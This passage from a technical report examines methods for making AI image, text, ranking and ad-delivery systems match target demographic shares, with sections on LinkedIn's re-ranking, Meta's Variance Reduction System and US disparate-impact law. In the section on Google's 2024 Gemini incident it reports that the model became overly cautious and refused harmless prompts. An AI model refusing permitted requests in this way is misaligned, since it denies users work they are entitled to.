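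A better test of that asked models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. After soft-target training, the total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.284 to 0.184 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.166 to 0.061 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but it rose from 0.066 to 0.187 for one Llama model. The training also made seven of the models worse at producing questions in a usable format. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test the gender or race of invented people, so it is unclear whether this training would help there.

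### Costs in quality and computation

Training a model until it fully meets a target can make its outputs worse. Khalifa and colleagues showed this with a pointwise constraint requiring every text to contain the word "amazing". They generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word, and trained the model on most of them. When the model was best at predicting the held-out texts, only 56% of its outputs contained "amazing". Further training raised the share, but by then the model was memorizing its training examples.

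In image models, the classifier used in training creates another risk. Shen and colleagues found that adjusting the U-Net, the part of Stable Diffusion that generates the image, could spoil skin texture and produce faces that the classifier labeled as one gender and people saw as the other. The scores did not reflect these defects. The version with an adjusted U-Net had a gender gap of 0.22, compared with 0.23 for the version with an adjusted text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt, and its pictures stayed closer to the originals. The researchers recommend changing the text encoder or the prompt. Training five artificial words to put in front of every prompt reduced the gap to 0.24.

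PopAlign has a setting that limits how far the model can move from the original. Loosening it brings the shares closer to the target but lowers picture quality. Baldelli's calibration training often hurt arithmetic performance, perhaps because it trained the models to give short answers without reasoning. Steering tokens had little effect on general ability. Qwen 7B's score on a mathematics test fell from 81.4 to 81.1, and its instruction-following score fell from 67.6 to 65.2.

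The computation required varies widely. Khalifa's slowest run took about 72 hours on two graphics processors for a model with only 117 million parameters, and each of Korbak's runs took about five days. PopAlign took 750 training steps on four processors. Baldelli's soft-target version took 189 updates, also on four processors, while the hard-target version took 1,988 because each of its examples is a single draw rather than a full set of correct probabilities.

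### Prompts unlike the training data

Shen and colleagues trained their model on a single sentence pattern, "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". On 40 prompts with more natural wording, the gender gap was 0.32, twice the gap on the training pattern. The racial gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

Steering tokens worked well on new occupations but not on longer texts. When Jiang and colleagues trained models on one country's occupations and tested them on the other's, the method's errors on gender were between 0.05 and 0.13, although ordinary fine-tuning did better for the two Llama models on even targets. But when they asked for a story about a day in the life of someone with a given job, the method hardly changed the characters' genders. With an even target for American occupations, Qwen 7B's error was 0.38 both before and after training. Control of sentiment did carry over to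 stories, with Qwen 1.5B's error falling from 0.30 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's own associations between jobs and genders become harder to override as the text gets longer. This is a serious limitation, because people are more likely to ask a chatbot for a story than for a character's gender alone.

Training can also change outputs for prompts where the change is unwanted. PopAlign treats every prompt that doesn't mention gender or race as neutral, which would include a request for a US president in the 1800s. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and exclude such prompts from their tests.

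All of these methods require access to the model's weights. Baldelli and colleagues point out that if someone can write down the distribution, a random number generator can sample from it exactly and with less compute. They see training as most useful when the request only implies the target and nobody can list the valid answers in advance.

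## Enforcing a target without retraining the generator

A company that rents a generative model can only change the requests it sends and choose among the results it gets. The simplest approach is to state the target in the request, for example by telling a language model that half of the chief executives it invents should be women.

### Asking the model to follow the target

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested whether models can follow such instructions. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to sample from 15 mathematical distributions, and collected 1,000 numbers for each in two ways. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test for only one of the 15 distributions, and the best passed for six. When each number came from a separate request, as it would with separate users, ten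 of the 11 models passed for none and the other passed for one.

With 1,000 samples, the test is strict. On a weighted coin that should give a 1 in 70% of cases, a model would fail if 66% of its answers were 1. But most misses were much larger. Over separate requests, eight of the 11 models were off by about 30 percentage points on this coin, roughly the error from always answering 1.

Another of their tests is closer to image generation. Six models each wrote 1,000 image-generator prompts describing a person in a coat, again with each prompt in a separate request. The instructions gave exact targets for gender and race from US census figures. The last column below is the total variation distance from the racial target.

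| Model | Men (target 49.5%) | Hispanic (target 20.0%) | Asian (target 6.5%) | Distance for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 0.0% | 33.5% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4% | 6.0% | 28.5% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 27.1% | 4.9% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7% | 6.5% | 17.0% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 10.3% | 29.1% | 0.26 |

Social stereotypes can't be the whole explanation, because the models did just as badly on coat color. The instructions specified seven colors in equal numbers, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

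In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) traced many such errors to a tendency to give the more probable answer nearly every time. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45% and "0" otherwise, and it answered "1" twice in 100 requests. When the target was just above 50%, it answered "1" nearly every time. Seven other models behaved in much the same way, and raising Gemini's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to its maximum made almost no difference. If a model treated people like this, a target of 33% women among chief executives would produce only men. The coat experiment fits this pattern less well, since GPT-4o wrote mostly men even though the target called for slightly more women than men.

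*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* traces much of the problem to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every stage, the average distance from five simple targets rose from 0.24 in the raw model to 0.44 after the last stage. Further training a Qwen model on code, without instructions, did not cause similar harm. This fits the earlier point that a model rewarded for each answer separately scores highest by repeating its best answer.

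The same models can closely match a target distribution within a single reply. When asked for 20 answers at once, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all came within five percentage points of every target. Over 200 separate requests for a fair coin toss, however, Claude gave the same side every time and GPT-5.4 was off by about 20 points. Gemini came within six points on the fair coin, but with a 70/30 coin it gave the more likely side almost every time.

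Someone who needs a small batch can therefore ask for a list and shuffle it. Shuffling matters because GPT-4o, for one, wrote its lists in nearly the same order each time. The lists also vary too little. If 15% of answers should be 1, a random list of ten would contain three or more 1s about 18% of the time, but most of the models that Yang and Zhang tested nearly always included exactly one 1. Lists also don't help a service whose users each ask for one picture.

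Newer models have not clearly solved this. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Google's models to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, with equal probability, in 1,024 separate requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server 70% of the time and two of the others almost never. There was also at least one server that Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose. Later models may do better, but a company can avoid the problem by making the random choice itself instead of asking the model to make it.

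### Drawing the attribute outside the model

The remedy takes a few lines of ordinary code:

1. A user asks for a picture of a chief executive.
2. The program draws "woman" or "man" from a random number generator, with the target probabilities.
3. It adds the chosen word to the prompt.
4. The model makes the picture.

As with steering tokens, the model then has to meet only a pointwise constraint: this picture should show a woman.

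The program can also pass the random number to a language model to convert into an answer. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colors. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered with the fifth color. Qwen models with at least 4 billion parameters did this reliably.

Letting the model run its own code is riskier. The Gemini models wrote reasonable code, but the system that ran it apparently used the same seed (the number that determines a "random" sequence) each time, so the answers repeated. Telling the models to set the seed from the clock solved this for Gemini 3 Pro but not always for Gemini 2.5. Even then, requests that arrived at nearly the same time could get related answers.

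A program that generates a whole batch of pictures can assign quotas instead of sampling groups at random. For a batch of 50 with an even target for women and men, it sends 25 prompts for each. This removes chance variation from the prompts, but rounding can exclude small groups. A group with a target of 3.4% should get 0.34 pictures in a batch of ten, which rounds to zero every time. Random sampling would include the group in about 29% of such batches.

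Quotas can also distort statistics that depend on pairs of pictures. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, using sets of 50 generated faces for testing face recognition software. The faces covered 16 combinations of gender, age and race. In a random set, 6.3% of pairs share a combination, but with quotas only 4.4% do. The software mostly confused faces that shared a combination, so its estimated rate of false matches was 4.7% with quotas, instead of the 6.4% that random draws would give.

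In the same experiment, the software classified two HiDream faces from the same combination as the same person 95% of the time, compared with 4% for another generator, Flux. This is a serious flaw because HiDream's shares could match the target exactly while it kept drawing what looked like the same 16 people.

### Race labels and skin tone

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system around quotas. The user picks a target, or GPT-4o proposes one based on published statistics and gives its sources and a confidence score. The system then divides the batch among prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian" and keeps a record of the target. They tested it on 30 occupations and six other descriptions of people, with 50 pictures for each prompt and target.

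In pictures of people in high-status jobs from a version of Stable Diffusion, the share with the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% to 30% when the target was equal shares. Across all the occupations, the squared error relative to equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin fell from 0.129 to 0.030, which is about the same as moving from a 59/33/8 split to a 46/33/21 split.

For occupations, however, the target doesn't match the measurement. The prompts name races because labor statistics are broken down by race, while Nizam and Davis measure skin tone because nobody can reliably read race from a generated face. Equal shares of White, Black and Asian doctors may not produce equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, since skin tone varies a great deal within each race. One example target for doctors also puts 19.3% of people in "Other", a category with no particular skin tone.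 Nizam and Davis acknowledge the mismatch and claim only that changing the target shifts skin tone in a predictable direction.

The six other prompts give a fairer test. For descriptions such as "a smiling person" or "a person suspected of a crime", the system found no suitable statistics, so it targeted equal shares of the six skin types. The prompts and the measurement therefore referred to the same thing. For the two prompts about crime, where the original pictures had leaned toward darker skin, every skin type ended up within about two percentage points of its target.

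Adding demographic words to prompts can also make the balance worse. Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, had average errors of 0.378 and 0.335, against 0.129 with no intervention. EntiGen gave 78% of people in high-status jobs dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this happens because training captions for people in such jobs often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin, which is the default. This would give the word "dark" a strong effect on the picture and "light" almost none.

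Quotas fix the shares of prompts, and the pictures match those shares only if the generator follows each prompt. The claim that quotas ensure the target whatever the model's tendencies is therefore too strong.

### When the model ignores the named attribute

How often generators follow such prompts depends on the request. Jiang and colleagues drew attributes at random, wrote them into prompts and checked 1,000 results for each task, using GPT-5.5 to label the pictures:

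| Request | Generator | Results that matched |
|---|---|---|
| A headshot of one medical worker with a stated gender, age group and race | HiDream | 97% |
| A photo of three medical workers with a stated mix of genders, ages and races | HiDream | 22% |
| A profile of a patient whose ZIP code falls in a stated quarter of a social vulnerability index | GPT-5.5 | 35% |

A group photo is harder because every person in it has to be right. If each of three people came out right 60% of the time, independently, only about 22% of the photos would be entirely right. The patient profiles fail because GPT-5.5 would have to recall or guess the index, a government measure of how vulnerable each area is, for the ZIP code it chose. Jiang and colleagues expect prompts to be least reliable for attributes that are obscure or have to be derived from other facts.

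### Selecting from repeated outputs

A company can make up for unreliable prompts by generating more results than it needs and keeping only some of them. Suppose a generator draws men 90% of the time and women the other 10%, and the target is an even split. An obvious method is to generate pictures until there is at least one of each gender, then choose a gender at random and keep one picture of that gender. This takes about 10.1 calls to the generator on average.

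Jiang and colleagues reverse the order. Their program first draws the category from the target, then generates pictures until one in that category appears. If p_i is the generator's own share of category i and q_i is the target share, the average number of calls for one picture is

Σ q_i / p_i = 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.6

The program must return a picture of a man half the time and a woman the other half. Because the generator draws 90% men, getting a man takes about 1.1 calls on average and getting a woman takes ten. The method works without knowing that percentage. Jiang and colleagues prove that, when the user needs one picture, no other method without that knowledge can match every possible target exactly with fewer calls on average.

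Large batches take slightly fewer calls per picture, because the program can save pictures of men generated while it is looking for women. A batch of 1,000 needs about 500 women, which takes about 5,000 calls, and those calls also produce more than enough men. As the batch grows, the number of calls per picture therefore approaches the largest ratio of target share to original share, which is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

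An average of 5.6 calls hides some long waits, since about one request in 20 needs more than 22. A company can set a cap, after which the program returns what it has, but the share of women then falls short of the target. For single pictures from the 90/10 generator, the formula gives:

| Maximum calls | Average calls | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.6 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.9 | 44% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 33% |
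| 5 | 2.6 | 20% |

Working in batches allows a better compromise between matching the target and limiting calls to the generator. In a simulation with eight categories, Jiang and colleagues reduced the KL divergence per output from about 0.19 to below 0.05 with roughly two calls per output, whereas an exact match would have taken nearly five.

Selection leaves the pictures within each category as they were, whereas naming a group in the prompt may exaggerate its features.

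Selection can't supply people whom the generator never produces, though. With a prompt that mentioned no demographics, HiDream's 1,000 medical headshots covered only three of the 16 demographic combinations, all young women. When the prompt told the model to pick a combination at random, the headshots covered five, again all women. Jiang and colleagues therefore applied selection to prompts that named an attribute. For headshots, about three calls per picture brought the divergence almost to zero, but these prompts already worked 97% of the time, so selection had little to fix. Group photos took about 12 calls each. A group photo with the wrong mix could still be used if it matched another mix in the target.

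When the prompt named the index, an exact match took 21 calls per patient profile. A second prompt left out the index and asked GPT-5.5 for a patient who lived near a US county that the program had drawn at random. These profiles were spread fairly evenly over the four quarters, and selection needed only 1.7 calls per profile. They were also more varied. In a typical set of 50, the five most common cities accounted for 16% of patients, compared with 39% when the prompt named the index. Giving the model random facts it can easily use may work better than naming the attribute itself.

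Errors in the attribute classifier do more harm in selection than in measurement. The classifier described earlier recognizes 90% of women and 95% of men. If 90% of the generator's pictures show men, a third of the pictures it labels as women actually show men. Selecting equal numbers by label would then give only 34% women, although counting with the same classifier would give 50%. Jiang and colleagues show how to correct for this when the error rates are known. To reach 50% women in this example, about 75% of the selected pictures should be labeled as women.

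### Steering pictures as they form

Companies that run an open model on their own computers can intervene earlier. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, forms a picture over many steps, and a program can adjust the picture between them. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, adjust a whole batch at once. Their program generates the batch, measures how far its shares are from the target, and works backward to find small changes at each step that would reduce the gap. It repeats this several times and penalizes large changes to keep the pictures realistic. The model's weights never change, and a user can set a new target for the next batch. Luan and colleagues report that their method matched the target more closely than the methods they compared it with.

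The program needs access to every step of the process, so it doesn't work with a rented model. It also needs an attribute classifier whose output changes smoothly with the picture. Steering each picture in a fixed direction is simpler but can increase the error. Fair Diffusion, an older method of this type, cut the average error in Nizam and Davis's comparison from 0.129 to 0.086. But for low-status jobs, where the model already tended to draw darker skin, it made the skin darker still and raised the error from 0.087 to 0.170.

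### Two public attempts

OpenAI made a change of this kind to its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company applied a new technique "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter", to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The change was evidently noticeable, but this figure doesn't measure how many people of each group the pictures showed, or how closely that mix matched the world's population.

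Google's attempt failed in public. In February 2024 it added pictures of people to its Gemini app, and within three weeks users were sharing the results. As Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reported, these included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for white people. Google suspended the generation of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, conceded that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". (This Raghavan was a senior vice president at Google, not the researcher who wrote about COMPAS.)

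The post, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better testing and launch procedures (Michigan Public, 2024).

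Google blamed its tuning for the Gemini case, so words added to prompts weren't the only cause. But any rule that diversifies pictures by default can cause the same problem. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) found that recent fixes had failed by either leaving pictures uniform or adding diversity where it didn't belong.

### What a context condition has to specify

The condition that OpenAI described, that a prompt names no race or gender, is easy to check but not sufficient. "A German soldier in 1943" names neither, so the rule would apply to it. A workable condition has to consider what the setting implies, and it has to do so for each attribute separately:

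| Prompt | What the prompt settles | What the program should draw |
|---|---|---|
| "A firefighter" | Neither race nor gender | Both, from the default target |
| "A Black teacher in a classroom" | Race | Gender only |
| "A US president in the 1800s" | Both | Neither |
| "A worker in a US aircraft factory in 1943" | Neither, but the time and place affect both | Both, from a target for that time and place |
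| "Actors in a modern play about Vikings" | Neither | Both, from the default target |

9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’* quotes the teacher example, which is one of Google's own examples of a request for a specific type of person. Switching the rule off for every historical prompt isn't enough in the factory worker example, because many women worked in such factories during the war and a generator left to its defaults might draw only men. A list of forbidden words won't work either, because a rule that stopped at the word "Vikings" would misread the request in the play example.

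The developer also has to decide how the program handles requests when it's unclear whether the setting determines race or gender. Suppose the setting does so in 2% of requests, and the program recognizes 95% of these but also wrongly exempts 5% of ordinary requests from the target. Out of a million requests, 1,000 would produce people whose race or gender doesn't fit the setting, and 49,000 ordinary ones would keep the generator's original shares. If the generator shows men in 90% of pictures on its own and the target is an even split, men would make up 52% of the pictures for ordinary requests instead of 50%.

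The larger group of errors therefore moves the overall share by only two points, which no user could notice from a single picture, while each of the 1,000 errors in the smaller group is obvious to the person who receives it. This favors leaving the prompt alone in doubtful cases, but not too often. If the program exempted 30% of ordinary requests, the share of men would rise to 62%. To find the balance, a developer has to test the two kinds of prompt separately, counting individual mistakes where the setting determines who should appear and measuring shares where it doesn't.

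## Enforcing a target in ranked lists and advertising

A search for job candidates returns a ranked list, and few recruiters read to the end. Suppose 60 men and 40 women match a search, and the women fill places 61 to 100. The full list has the right shares of men and women, but a recruiter who reads only the first 25 results sees no women.

A top-k constraint applies the target to the first k places, such as the first 25. It treats those places as equal, so a list can meet the target with all the women at the bottom of the first page. Shares of exposure account for position by weighting each place by the attention it gets. A group's share of exposure is the total weight of its places divided by the total weight of the list. A common choice for the weight of place i is 1/log₂(i + 1), which makes first place worth 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33. In a list of ten with four women,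 the women get 27% of the exposure if they are in the last four places and 56% if they are in the first four. These weights are a convention, and a company that records what its users look at could use measured weights instead.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking rule

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn applied a target to Recruiter, its tool for finding job candidates. For each search, the target is the gender mix among all members who match the recruiter's criteria. If a group's target share is p, the number of its members in the first k places should be at least pk rounded down and at most pk rounded up. This should hold for every k, so that the list is close to the target wherever the recruiter stops reading.

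The program fills the list from the top. At each place:

1. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, the program takes that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. If no group is about to fall short, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

Suppose the target is 40% women and 60% men, and the model scores all six men in a list of ten slightly higher than all four women. Ranking by score alone would put the women last. The re-ranking rule gives this order:

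| Place | Minimum women so far | Maximum women so far | Candidate chosen | Women so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Man | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Man | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Woman | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Man | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Woman | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Man | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | Man | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | Woman | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | Man | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | Woman | 4 |

The women's share of exposure rises from 27% to 33%, still below 40% because each woman enters at the last place the rule permits. If the women had outscored all the men, they would have taken places 1, 3, 6 and 8 and received 48% of the exposure. Scores therefore still affect who gets exposure under the rule, though less in longer lists, where rounding matters less.

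The rule always works for up to three groups but can fail with four or more. Suppose two groups should each have 40% of the places and two others 10% each. If the small groups have the best candidates, they take the first two places. Both large groups are then due a candidate in third place, but only one can have it. Geyik and colleagues also designed methods that look further ahead and proved that one of them always meets the minimums. In simulations, the simple rule was clearly better than these methods at keeping high-scoring candidates near the top. LinkedIn chose the simple rule because it was easy to build and because testing several methods on live users would have been less practical. The rule also suits gender, which has few categories.

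LinkedIn ranks candidates in two stages, and the first stage passes only some of them to the second. The company re-ranks at both stages because the second stage can't add women whom the first stage left out. Because re-ranking is a separate step, engineers can change the scoring model without rebuilding the constraint.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked lists and the rest saw candidates in order of score. Re-ranking raised the share of searches in which both genders met their minimum at every place from 33% to 95%. Among the top 100 results, the less well represented gender typically had about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and about 99% with it. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies changed by no more than 1%, which chance could easily explain. LinkedIn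 then introduced the rule for all Recruiter users worldwide.

The test is good evidence that a company can enforce this kind of target without much harm to its business. But the message counts were totals for all candidates, so they don't show whether women received more messages, let alone more jobs.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

An advertising platform decides separately whether to show an ad each time someone opens a page, so there is no list to reorder. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, for discrimination in housing ads. It alleged, among other things, that Meta's algorithms used protected characteristics, such as race and sex, to choose which of the people targeted by an advertiser saw an ad. The two sides had a settlement ready the same day, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to the Justice Department's page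 on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

Meta had already restricted targeting by age, gender and postcode for some ads. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw an ad. The new system therefore compares the people who see each ad with those who could have seen it.

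*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta sets the target. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting criteria and has seen at least one ad on Meta in the last 30 days. The target for each group is its share of all the ad impressions (single showings of an ad) that this audience received over those 30 days, so people who see more ads count for more. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible but women received 60% of the impressions, the target is 60% women.

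Meta then measures each group's share of the new ad's impressions. It uses "variance" to mean the total variation distance between these shares and the target, so an ad with a 50/50 target that goes 40% to men and 60% to women has a variance of 10%. Users report their own sex. Meta estimates race, imperfectly, from surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

To correct a gap, the system changes what the advertiser bids. An automatic auction picks the ad with the highest total value:

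total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality

Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, so it loses to an ad with a total value of 0.13. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the apartment ad's total value rises to 0.14 and it wins.

The part of the system that decides whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the user's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that, if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using race and sex directly. This resembles Lipton's point about hidden group labels, since the summary can help only if it carries information about group membership.

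### The agreed tolerances and the reported results

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on two limits for variance, 10% and 5%, and on the share of housing ads that had to stay within each. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024:

| Attribute and limit | Required, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Required, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
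|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met its requirement by a smaller margin in late 2023, when Guidehouse reported that 58.8% of ads with at least 300 impressions were within the 5% limit for race.

Chance makes some misses unavoidable. If impressions were independent and the target was an even split, an unbiased ad with 300 impressions would miss the 5% limit for sex about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions it would almost never miss. Since 15.5% of larger ads are allowed to miss this limit, most of that allowance is a concession to Meta.

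Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got identical figures, which mainly confirms that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. The firm had no access to individual users' records, so it also tested Meta's procedure on artificial data. It found that the results depend partly on how sure Meta must be of someone's race before assigning it, and considered Meta's cutoff of 50% reasonable.

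### An independent test

Imana and colleagues checked the system from outside by buying ads. They made six ads, including ones for a hair product, golf and two universities, and ran each with and without a "housing" label, which switches the system on. They ran 36 of these pairs for a day each, spending up to $20 per ad, with separate but similar audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records.

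In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10% without the system. With it, the variance was below 10% every time and below 5% in 15 tests. For gender, the variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests even without the system. These figures probably overstate how well the system works, because Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's target and estimated it by averaging the results of ads that ran with the system on. But the audience did change. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience for the unlabeled hair-product ad and about 43% to 44% for the labeled one.

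But the system also reduced the number of people each ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12.0%. Both groups saw less of the hair-product ad in four of six comparisons. Researchers call this leveling down, and the settlement doesn't prevent it.

Advertisers can balance an audience without reaching fewer people. When Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, they usually reached more people from every group than a single campaign did with Meta's system. However, this approach openly sorts people by race and sex, which raises its own legal questions, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences.

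They also found two weaknesses in what the settlement measures. It counts impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would meet an even target. It also counts every ad equally, however many people see it. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 10% limit for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta has done this.

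### Where the system stands in late 2026

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* gives June 27, 2026 as the end of the oversight period. As of November 2025, its copy of the court docket showed no filings after January 2023, and so no extension. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews by Guidehouse, the latest covering the period to August 2024.

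Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still restricts how advertisers may target housing ads, but it doesn't mention the Variance Reduction System. Neither does *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), Meta's developer log of changes to its advertising tools, which runs to November 5. The log's omission is weak evidence either way, because a developer log needn't cover a system that advertisers can't control. These documents don't establish whether Meta kept the system running after the scheduled end of oversight, or whether anyone outside the company still checks it.

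### Who set the targets, and for which pool

LinkedIn chose its own target, citing its goal of creating economic opportunity and its customers' interest in finding diverse candidates. It could change the target without asking anyone. Meta and the government negotiated the target for Meta's housing ads, and a court approved the settlement.

Outside pressure may have made Meta's system more effective for housing ads. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no tolerances. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users made up 55% to 60% of its audience, much closer to the result with no label than to the result with the housing label. This was a small test of one ad, but it suggests that the voluntary version is weaker.

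Both companies set the target separately for each search or ad, so one landlord's ad shown mostly to White users can't offset another landlord's ad shown mostly to Black users.

Both also take the eligible pool as given. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches a search as qualified, and they rely on this assumption to link their target to equal opportunity. Suppose women are 40% of the engineers in a city who could do a job but only 25% of those who match the search, because the recruiter asked for a job title that few women hold. The re-ranked list will then be about 25% women. The pool also excludes anyone without a LinkedIn profile.

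For housing ads, the advertiser's choices define the pool. If an advertiser could restrict an ad to men, an all-male audience would match the target perfectly. The targeting rules are therefore as important as the bid adjustments. Meta doesn't let housing advertisers choose a gender or an age range, and in the United States they must include everywhere within at least 15 miles of a chosen location. But an area of that size can still have few Black residents, perhaps because of past housing discrimination. If Black users receive 5% of the ad impressions there, their target share of the impressions for a new apartment ad will also be about 5%.

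## What the law requires, permits and forbids

A US employer can be liable under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, both for hiring one group at a much lower rate than another and for what it does to close the gap.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) forbids employers from refusing to hire someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The characteristic need only be one motivating factor among several. A hiring model that adds or subtracts points for being a woman is a clear case of disparate treatment.

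Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that excludes one group more often than another without a good enough reason. Under the traditional reading, intent doesn't matter. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performance on the job, and both excluded Black workers more often. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes the steps in a case:

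1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A hiring model may combine hundreds of inputs, which makes it hard to name the "particular practice" in step 1. The 1991 act lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements, and many models probably meet that condition.

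To avoid disparate impact, an employer has to check its results by group, but acting on what it finds can be disparate treatment. New Haven, for example, threw out a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case.

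The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and the Fair Housing Act, the law behind Meta's settlement, forbids the same discrimination in housing. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but warned that liability for a statistical gap alone would push companies toward racial quotas.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't state how large a gap has to be. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one, and generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. If an employer selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B, the ratio is

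0.24 / 0.45 = 0.53

To reach a ratio of 0.80, the employer would have to select 36% of group B. The employer's current selection rates are the same as the lender's approval rates in the earlier equalized-odds example, so that lender would also fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. With 1,000 applicants in group B, the lender would need to make 120 more loans to comply. Only 40 of the people it had refused would repay, so at least 80 of the new loans would end in default.

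The ratio is unreliable in small samples. An employer that hires four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. In large samples, a ratio of 0.90 can reflect a gap far too large to be due to chance. The guidelines allowed for both situations, and 0.80 was never a legal limit, since an employer could lose with a ratio above it or win with a ratio below it by justifying its test.

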